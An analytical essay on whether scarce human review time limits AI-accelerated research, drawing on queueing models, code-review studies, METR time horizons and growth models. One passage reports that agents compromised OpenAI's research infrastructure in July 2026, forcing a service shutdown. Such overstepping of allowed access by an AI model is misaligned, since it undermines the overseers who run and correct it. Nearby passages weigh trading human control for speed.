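Adding people to a project can slow it down. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats the novel part of a task as the part that can't run in parallel. It cites Brooks's law, under which communication overhead grows with the square of a team's size. A team of five has 10 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of ten has 45.

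More thinkers and faster thinkers therefore have very different effects. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times faster than a person. Thirty copies thinking at human speed would still need 83 hours for the project above. A single copy thinking 30 times faster would make each decision in 8 minutes and finish in 6 hours. (The example leaves out long training runs, which delay a project whoever makes the decisions.)

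The threefold limit comes from the assumption that decisions took a third of the original time. The forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* considers a case in which activities that AI barely speeds up are 1% of the workload, so the limit is 100-fold. It adds that excellent choices of experiment could partly compensate for slowness elsewhere. In the example, better choices might mean fewer steps, and a 10-step project would take 42 hours.

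When agents are this fast, one person can't get around the limit by running several projects at once. When each step took 8 hours, a researcher with assistants could make decisions for three projects in rotation without delaying any. With agents that take 10 minutes per step, a single project keeps the researcher busy 96% of the time, so two projects take about 160 hours in rotation, against 167 one after the other. The blog post *The Orchestration Tax is You* compares a person's judgement to a lock that only one agent can hold at a time, so starting eight agents only makes more agents wait.

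Another blog post, *the human is the new bottleneck*, describes Harold Pashler's laboratory finding that the brain must finish selecting a response to one task before it starts selecting a response to another. Its author admits that it is a stretch to apply these experiments on reflexes to supervising agents. The experiments are at most suggestive about decisions that take hours, though anyone who has tried to judge two experiments at once has probably noticed a similar limit.

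### When results wait in line

A four-hour decision needn't involve four hours of thought. The result may spend most of that time waiting for somebody to look at it. The simplest standard model of such a line has one reviewer who handles results in the order they arrive. If the reviewer is busy a fraction ρ of the time, then

average wait before the review starts = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average review time.

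When a reviewer is busy 50% of the time, the average wait equals the review time. At 90% the wait is nine times the review time, and at 95% it is 19 times. A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has little spare time to work off a backlog, and can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon.

The table applies this to the 20-step project, with 10 minutes of agent work per step and reviews that average 24 minutes. The reviewer also handles results from many other projects.

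| Reviewer busy | Average wait | Wait plus review | 20-step project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 minutes | 48 minutes | 19 hours |
| 80% | 96 minutes | 2 hours | 43 hours |
| 90% | 3.6 hours | 4 hours | 83 hours |
| 95% | 7.6 hours | 8 hours | 163 hours |

The model assumes that results arrive at random, at a steady average rate that doesn't depend on the length of the line. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, which means they vary a lot, that no result leaves the line before it is reviewed, and that the line has had time to settle. If every review took the same time, the waits would be half as long. The formula also overstates the delay when agents stop work until they get an answer. For example, a researcher with eight agents can have at most seven results waiting while reading another.

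A lab whose senior researchers are its scarcest input will want to use nearly every hour of their time, but the table shows that waits become long when reviewers are that busy. Reducing a reviewer's load from 90% to 50% would make the project more than four times faster, though the reviewer would handle only five ninths as many results.

The example also shows how hiring can speed up a single project. If a second, equally good reviewer takes results from the same queue, each reviewer is busy 45% of the time, and the average wait falls from 3.6 hours to about 6 minutes. The project then takes 13 hours instead of 83. Hiring can't shorten the 24 minutes of thought, but it can remove most of the waiting if the second reviewer knows enough to make the decision.

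Labs don't publish how busy their reviewers are, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. If an hour of agent work needed ten minutes of human attention (an invented figure), reviewing agents' work would take up about 52% of a researcher's day, and agents would wait on average about as long as a review takes. If agent use then rose by another 80%, reviewing would take up 93% of the day, and the average wait would be about 13 times the review time. A lab could go from barely noticeable delays to serious ones within a few months.

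### A software company that doubled its output

The best measurements of overloaded reviewers come from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

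One study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months to estimate how much output would have changed anyway. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier level. The main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, at 1.46-fold, and it is inexact because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

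The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

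Careful review also got slower. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before volume rose, more than about 114 hours at the peak, and still more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered sooner, but only because more changes skipped human review or got a quick approval.

In the one-reviewer model, doubling the workload of someone who is busy 45% of the time makes waits 11 times longer. The company's delays grew far less because people read less of the code closely. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers could have commented on more than three a month, so the limit was probably the time they were willing to take from their own work. A company could change that by rewarding careful review as well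 as merged code.

The thinner review caused no damage that He and colleagues could detect. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers who submitted AI-written code didn't spend disproportionate effort fixing it afterwards. These measures can miss outages and code that is hard to maintain, so they are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weak evidence against a slow decline.

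Other companies seem to have the same problem. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%. Human code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

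It is less clear how far this applies to research. Frontier labs write a lot of code, so their engineering is probably much like this company's. But most pull requests don't depend on the one before, so a two-day wait for one needn't delay the others, whereas in a chain of experiments it delays everything that follows. A software company can also skip human review fairly safely when automated tests catch most faults and a bad change is easy to reverse. No comparable test shows whether a research direction is good, and a lab may learn that it chose badly only after a large training run. So the study is good evidence that people become overloaded and start approving work they haven't examined, but much weaker evidence of how long a lab's research decisions take.

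The estimates also come from a single company that was keen on AI and did not limit spending on its tools. He and his colleagues regard them as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

### Epoch AI on the limits of parallel research

The study measured delays with people still in charge of review, but some delays would remain without them. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI) that research speeds up only as far as a lab can divide it into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Two teams that write the same paper add no more to knowledge than one team would, unlike two factories, which make twice as many robots as one.

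In standard growth models, doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however large the effort already is. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a model of this kind and finds that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. In Tadepalli's model, which is also of this kind, λ makes extra effort less effective but never useless. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

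He therefore adds an input called parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. Effective research effort is then whichever is smaller, the effort available or the effort the lab can use in parallel. For example, with λ at 0.7, a thousandfold increase in effort would normally speed up progress about 126-fold. If the lab could use only 50 times today's effort, the speed-up would stop at about 15-fold, and the other 95% of the effort would add nothing. (The limit of 50 is invented.)

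Progress after full automation depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result holds. If it rises faster than the technology but more slowly than research effort, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

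Trammell gives two reasons for expecting a limit in AI research. First, experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any single experiment. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from each other's results and spread themselves sensibly over the promising directions.

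He also gives several counterarguments. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Each copy may also become a better researcher, which would speed up progress without adding more copies. Copies presumably won't leave to found competitors. They currently tend to share biases, but developers should eventually be able to make them more varied than any human team.

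Trammell believes that research has usually been limited more by a lack of researchers than by how much work can be done in parallel. Nobody has measured how close AI research is to the limit on parallel work, and Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how far slow processes could hold back AI progress. Trammell's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust models with no limit on parallel work, but labs can't yet use it to judge whether that limit is near.

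His argument concerns research that AI has fully automated, but it is probably stronger before full automation. A thousand agents can read the same experiment log within seconds. But if a person chooses the next direction, that person must first read the agents' results and think about them, so the lab gets only part of the gain in coordination.

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Experimenters could also test how much waiting for human decisions slows the work by making agents wait ten minutes, an hour or a day for each approval.

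### Ways to cut the waiting

Labs can reduce the delay without making anyone think faster. The table applies four methods to the 20-step project, where each step takes 10 minutes of agent work and 4 hours for a decision. The other assumptions are illustrative and explained below.

| Method | Time for the project | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 hours | |
| One review session a day | 160 hours | Slower projects, though one reviewer can handle more of them |
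| Rules settle half the decisions | 47 hours | Nobody looks at results that fit a rule |
| Agents try two options at each step, three steps ahead | 31 hours | 90 runs instead of 20 |
| AI makes 15 of the 20 decisions | 23 to 32 hours | Less human control |

Batching decisions saves the reviewer's time but slows each project. Suppose a 24-minute review consists of 10 minutes to recall the background and 14 minutes to decide. Reviewing four results with the same background together takes 66 minutes instead of 96, which would cut a 90% workload to about 62%. But a project can't batch its own successive decisions, because each one arises only after the previous one has been made. With one session a day, 20 decisions take 20 working days, about twice as long as before. Batching therefore suits a lab with many independent projects and too few reviewers, but does harm when one project holds up everything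 else.

A lab can also approve classes of action in advance. A researcher might let agents repeat a change on a model twice the size if it improves the small test's result by more than 1%, and tell them to drop it if the result gets worse. The 47 hours in the table include 4 hours for writing such rules. The rules work for results the researcher foresaw, but an agent following them would also scale up an improvement caused by a bug, which a person might have found suspicious. He and colleagues advise companies to decide beforehand which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

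Running several branches at once uses computing power to save human time. If agents prepare only the next step for every option while the researcher thinks, the lab saves at most 10 minutes a step, and the project still takes 80 hours. To save much more, the agents have to work several steps ahead. With two options at each step, three steps need 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 runs, and the researcher then picks the best path in one sitting. The project takes seven sittings and 90 runs, of which only 20 end up on the chosen path. With four options at each step, it takes 524 runs. These figures optimistically assume that comparing many results takes no longer than judging one.

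Running separate branches in parallel takes little compute when each run needs a few minutes on a few chips, but it is impossible when each run takes up a good part of a data centre. It helps least if experiments limit the lab's progress, as sceptics of a human limit believe. Branches can also duplicate one another, a risk of parallel research that *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns about.

In the table, letting AI decide small matters saves the most time. There are already signs of this at OpenAI, at least for technical problems. Several teams there have held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team has stopped holding them. A researcher who gets an answer from an agent doesn't have to wait for a colleague to be free.

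In the example, a person makes every fourth decision and AI makes the three in between. If AI never errs, the project takes 23 hours. If each AI decision has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong one sends the agents back to the last human decision, the project takes about 32 hours on average, still far less than 83. The 32-hour figure assumes that the person notices every mistake at the next check. If nobody notices the mistakes, the chance that all 15 AI decisions are right is only about 21%.

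In ordinary programming, some developers forbid human review of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes such a rule from the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents. The study also reports that heavy review loads can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Requiring people to make every decision may therefore preserve less control than giving them fewer decisions and enough time for each. Policy may still require human approval for some decisions, however well AI could make them.

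Weaker control can also cause delays later. In July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with much stricter limits. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. The 20-step project takes about that long, two working weeks, when a person makes every decision.

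## Whether the human limit already shows in research output

If a shortage of human researchers is already limiting research at the labs, progress should have fallen well behind the growth of AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. No published measure shows AI progress speeding up by nearly that much.

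The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap that a human limit predicts depends on how many AI workers per researcher the lab started with and what share of its research tasks is automated. In Tadepalli's model, with a σ of 0.61 and half the tasks automated, going from 10 AI workers per researcher to 1,000 raises a lab's research capacity by only 35%. The same 100-fold growth almost quadruples capacity if the lab starts with one AI worker for every ten researchers. With 90% of tasks automated, going from 10 to 1,000 raises capacity 19-fold. Labs don't publish either figure.

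### How fast AI has been improving

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models' results on many benchmarks on a single scale. As of September 2026, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, scores 167. That is about 16 points a year, hardly faster than the average of 14 since September 2024, although labs greatly increased their use of AI in research over that time. The AI labour may still have helped, because ideas get harder to find and the index's rise might have slowed without it.

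Other measures did speed up, but probably for a reason other than the automation of research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it hadn't seen. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning models came out before labs handed much of their research to agents.

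*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at making two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace within one year. In September 2026 the company found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. It did find a smaller speed-up, which thezvi reports was estimated at 1.5-fold or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7-fold in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5.

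METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, gives a higher estimate of the speed-up, partly because it includes models the company hasn't released. The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that the speed-up is about twofold but considers anything from 1.3 to 3 possible. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

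If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of double. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its threshold already, according to thezvi. The two judgements are compatible if progress was slower between 2018 and 2024 than in METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but it is "hard to say exactly how much", and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis (full reply in ETV Bharat).

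According to Infobae, METR gives reasons to doubt its own figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the work. Infobae's account of these possible obstacles doesn't mention staff time.

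A near doubling is evidence against a very tight human limit. It is also well above the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi. But a near doubling doesn't show that the limit is far off. In Tadepalli's model, a lab that has automated half its tasks can raise its research capacity almost sixfold before it reaches the human limit. Its pace would double before then, and it could still run short of human hours soon afterwards.

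### Naam's reading of OpenAI's task data

Benchmarks may also fail to show whether human researchers are limiting output. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He bases this partly on OpenAI's chart of its models' performance on real research tasks inside the company, which he reads as flat. He says AI still automates only short pieces of the research process.

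Naam returned to the subject with newer data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which looks at the length of task that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time in real work. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, would imply. He finds a similar gap in data from Google. He uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't released comparable detail.

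This is what one would expect if the remaining tasks are messy and people have to keep stepping in. But people choose which work to hand over, and they probably give better models vaguer and harder tasks. A four-hour task in October may therefore be harder than one in June, so the success rate could stay flat even as the models improved. The data also show that people are still needed, but not whether they are short of time.

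Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites METR's report and an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel against Naam. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. If he is right, flat results on real tasks today are weak evidence of what to expect next year. The comparison is weaker for work that has no proof to check, such as choosing what to investigate.

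METR's report doesn't really contradict the task data either, because AI that mostly assists people, as it does at Anthropic, can double a lab's pace and still fail at long tasks on its own.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the loop directly. They estimate that research productivity has to rise about 15% with each point on the Capabilities Index for acceleration to be self-sustaining. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%.

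The threshold comes from a condition with three factors:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less training compute. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic progress divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. For the last factor they use 6.5, the slope of a line fitted to models' index scores against the natural logarithm of their training compute. The middle factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.154.

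If algorithms become twice as efficient, the index rises by 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points. With a return of 1, those 4.5 points have to make the lab's research at least twice as productive, or the next doubling will take longer than the last.

The actual gain falls short of that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the meantime, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview. That is two doublings, or about one every 8 points, but productivity needed to double every 4.5 points. The gain per point was 9% ((ln 4)/16).

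Both numbers depend on weak inputs. The next table changes one at a time and recalculates.

| Change to one input | Threshold | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| AI slowed engineers down at the start | 15% | 10% |
| The true gain was twofold | 15% | 4% |
| Human work has a weight of one third in research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |

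The starting point hardly matters. In a trial from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, and the second row uses that figure. Later results suggest that AI saves time, but the estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) estimates that returning programmers from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and that new recruits needed 4% less. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher because the programmers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment may have been the ones for which AI was most useful.

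The fourfold gain matters much more, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, it noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold.

The staff also reported gains in their own work, but a lab's research depends on experiments as well as labour. If labour has a weight of one third, the figure Ho and Whitfill used, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. By that calculation, the loop would have to be about five times stronger, which is at the low end of Naam's range.

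**The pace of algorithmic progress** is the only input in the table that reverses the conclusion. Published estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and at tenfold the threshold drops below the 9%. The index gives some reason to doubt the tenfold figure. With a slope of 6.5, a rise of 15 points a year corresponds to a tenfold rise in training computing and algorithmic efficiency combined. Algorithms could account for all of that only if bigger training runs had contributed nothing. Threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency and 4.5-fold growth in training computing would add about 17 points a year, which is close to the observed rise.

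The 9% is also an average over more than a year of releases, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October was double their figure for Mythos 5. Taken at face value, that doubling would exceed the threshold if the two models were less than 4.5 index points apart. But it comes from quick Slack polls and would need the same correction for experiments. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

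METR's newer figure suggests a stronger effect than its headline implies. Suppose the index rises at 1.9 times its old pace and training computing keeps growing as before. Algorithms must then supply the whole increase, and under the assumptions above they would have to be improving about three times as fast. (Anthropic's version of the index may have a different slope, so this is very rough.)

None of these calculations directly tests for a human limit. The condition doesn't include human hours separately, and a gain of 9% per point could be low because there were too few researchers or chips, or because the models didn't help much.

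### More code, few more releases

Ordinary software gives a cleaner comparison, since most programs don't need a large training run before release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that downloads didn't rise to match.

A simple version of Amdahl's law can reproduce these two numbers. If coding originally took 36% of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times faster, while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. The other 64% would include deciding what to build, testing and review, and people do much of that work. This fits what He and colleagues found at a company that doubled its output, where human review became thinner and careful reviews took longer.

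A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain this gap, so the finding is more useful here than most evidence from outside the labs. But a shortage of human time isn't the only other possible explanation. Programmers may have used AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as extra tests and small clean-ups, and that code wouldn't lead to many releases however much time people had. The 180% figure is also the largest estimate, so the typical gap may be smaller. Downloads are also limited by users' interest in new software, which has no obvious counterpart in AI research.

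### A test with a fixed goal

One experiment on AI research itself rules out two of the possible explanations. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with contributors suggested that human work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their gains roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, counting both the agents and the chips for their experiments.

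The agents didn't have to wait for a person to set the goal, and spending more on chips brought little further gain. They stalled because they could no longer find improvements, on a task where people still could. This is good evidence for the assumption behind the human limit, that more copies can't make up for an ability every copy lacks. But the curve comes from a single run, and later models may improve much further before levelling off.

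### Which shortage explains the gap?

The gap between AI labour and results at the labs has at least five plausible explanations, and each should leave different evidence inside a lab.

| Explanation | What the lab would see | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Too few human hours | Finished AI work waits for someone to read it | Waiting time before each human decision |
| Too few chips | Approved experiments wait for machines | Waiting time for chips, and computing by use |
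| Extra AI work of little value | The lab never uses most of what AI produces | Share of technical advances that come from AI |
| Results not yet visible | Internal models are well ahead of released ones | Index scores by date of training |
| Ideas getting harder to find | More of every input buys less progress | Research spending and algorithmic efficiency over time |

Some evidence supports the last two explanations. METR's estimate rose when it added unreleased models, so delay explains part of the gap. Noahpinion reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, which would hold back results even at a lab with plenty of staff and chips.

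More than one of these explanations can be true. If experiments need chips and a person has to interpret each one, easing either shortage may leave research limited by the other.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive way to find out which shortage matters most. A lab could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers below are calculated for three simple cases in which doubling both doubles progress.

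| | Twice the researchers | Twice the chips | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are short and nothing can replace them | +100% | 0% | +100% |
| Chips are short and nothing can replace them | 0% | +100% | +100% |
| Each partly replaces the other, with chips weighted two thirds | +26% | +59% | +100% |

Managers would be guessing, and a manager who wants a bigger team has reason to guess high. Their answers would still be more informative than answers about personal productivity, because they concern what the whole lab is short of. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer to randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing, and suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. That substitute wouldn't work here, because using it assumes that AI can replace the people whose scarcity is in doubt.

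They also want labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers counted separately from engineers. If a few senior people are the limit, total headcount could double without much effect on research output.

The 14 measures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose would supply much of the remaining evidence. Software could record how much time researchers spend on activities such as designing experiments, directing AI and reviewing its output. If the share spent on reviewing kept rising while unreviewed results accumulated, a shortage of human hours would be a likely cause. A breakdown of computing by use would show how much goes to experiments and how much to AI workers. They also propose tracking computing as a percentage of research spending, but, as with Anthropic's accounts, that total alone wouldn't show which input is scarce.

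Headcount is ambiguous too, because a lab might keep hiring while AI takes over more of its work, as in Fourie's model. A fall in research staff would be a clearer sign that the human limit had eased, unless the lab had run short of money or changed its plans.

None of the 14 tracks how long work waits for a person. Time records would show that a researcher spent 24 minutes on a review, but not that the result had waited seven hours for it. Waiting time should be one of the easier figures to collect, since an agent's logs can record when it asked for a decision and when it got one. Labs could publish the median wait and the slowest tenth of waits without revealing what the research was about.

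Even complete data might give little warning of a change. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that a single human task, such as setting the overall direction, could hold back a lab that had automated nearly everything else. If AI learned that task, progress could speed up dramatically, but the share of work that is automated would barely change.

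## How long the human limit could last

Human hours stop limiting research once AI has learned enough of the tasks that only people can do now. Labs don't publish how fast that is happening, but Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to make a rough and very uncertain estimate. The human-only share of research could fall from half to a twentieth in less than a year, or the drop could take about five years.

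### From task length to automated share

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can manage by how long a skilled person would need for them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals attempt most of the tasks in a suite of over a hundred, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the person's working time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

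To turn a horizon into an automated share, Tadepalli orders all research tasks by the time a skilled person needs for them and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The human-only share is the fraction of all working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon.

How quickly that share shrinks depends on how many hours belong to very long tasks. Tadepalli assumes a power law, so that above some length h₀

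human-only share = share at h₀ × (h/h₀)^(−k),

where h is the horizon and k is the tail index. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the share by 2^(−k). At the baseline k of 1.31, this factor is 0.40, so AI takes over 60% of the remaining human work. If people still do 50 of every 100 hours, the next three doublings leave them 20, 8 and 3. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, where k is 0.52, they leave 35, 24 and 17.

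The estimate of k is 0.52 for METR tasks longer than one hour, 0.73 for those longer than two and 1.31 for those longer than four. These values would be roughly equal if the data followed a single power law. The top of the range, 1.87, comes from a study of programmers working on their own open-source projects. METR had asked them for tasks of two hours or less, so the study includes few long tasks.

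The baseline is probably too high for a similar reason. Tadepalli leaves out tasks that no person completed in METR's trials, including many of the longest. Adding long tasks would lower k and make the projected dates later.

### From half of research to a twentieth

A fall from 50% to 5% is a tenfold reduction, so the number of doublings it takes, n, satisfies 2^(−kn) = 1/10, which gives n = 3.32/k. At the baseline, that is about 2.5 doublings. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate the fall would take about 11 months.

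| Tail index, k | Doublings needed | Time if the full trend continues | Time with software progress alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 6.4 | 2.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 0.73 | 4.6 | 1.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.31 | 2.5 | 11 months | 2.0 years |
| 1.87 | 1.8 | 8 months | 1.4 years |

The last column is for a lab whose training runs stop getting bigger. Tadepalli credits 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more training compute. The column assumes software keeps improving at its past pace, but labs achieved that pace while their staff was growing about 2.4-fold a year. Without new staff, software progress would probably slow down unless AI labour made up the difference.

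The trend may also slow. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of labs' computing budgets. At threefold growth a year, the fall from 50% to 5% would take 19 months at the baseline k and four years at the lowest k.

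The table gives durations rather than dates because nobody outside the labs knows when the human-only share reaches 50%. One rough check suggests the baseline is too fast. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude didn't lead fell from about 99% to 74% in the six months to August 2026, while under the baseline formula it would have fallen to about 28%. The difference is large, although the comparison isn't quite fair, since the power law covers only long tasks and AI may be able to do tasks that it doesn't yet lead.

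### What task length leaves out

METR's own results contradict the assumption that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. An agent running on GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Something other than length made the second group hard for it. If the same thing makes research judgement hard for AI, the work left to people will be harder to automate than its length implies.

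A 50% success rate is also too low for many purposes. A lab can use an agent that fails half the time if failures are easy to spot, as with code that doesn't run, but it can't safely let such an agent choose the settings for a three-month training run.

Requiring higher reliability delays the date when agents can do tasks of a given length, but it needn't slow the growth in task length, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate. Tadepalli cites a model by Toby Ord in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. In that model the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so the 99% horizon would take about six doublings, or 2.2 years, to reach the current length of the 50% horizon. METR hasn't measured 99% horizons, which would need many more tasks,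 but it expects them to follow a similar trend.

Current tests can't follow the trend much further. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks in its suite that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By February, it was describing the larger suite as nearly saturated, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If people still do half of research when the horizon is 16 hours, then at the baseline k their share falls to 5% when the horizon reaches about 93 hours. At a k of 0.52, the horizon has to reach about 1,340 hours, or eight months of full-time work. In both cases, the entire fall from half to 5% would happen beyond the range that METR can measure reliably.

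METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they suit people who are new to a project. Someone with years of experience at a lab could do much more in the same time. METR has found similar growth in AI's horizons for other kinds of work, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon for research judgement were 100 times shorter than its horizon on METR's tasks and grew at the same rate, it would be about 2.4 years behind.

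Some judgements take little time, though. A senior researcher might choose between two experiments in an hour, but only after ten years of learning how. Tadepalli's ordering puts that decision among tasks that AI could already do in 2025, and gives it little weight because it takes few hours. The blog post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues against forecasting research progress from time horizons partly for this reason. Labs can easily generate training examples for writing code or spotting bugs, but they have far fewer for judging ideas, because it often takes a long time to find out whether an idea was good.

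OpenAI's usage data fit this argument. Its researchers gave agents more of every kind of work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. The small fraction is weak evidence, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code that implements it.

Some evidence also suggests that AI is not far behind in judgement. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the AI 2027 scenario, mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. The test used tasks whose answers P-Zero could verify, so it suggests that AI can learn to judge ideas when the outcome is clear. It does not show how well AI would choose a research direction that takes a year to assess.

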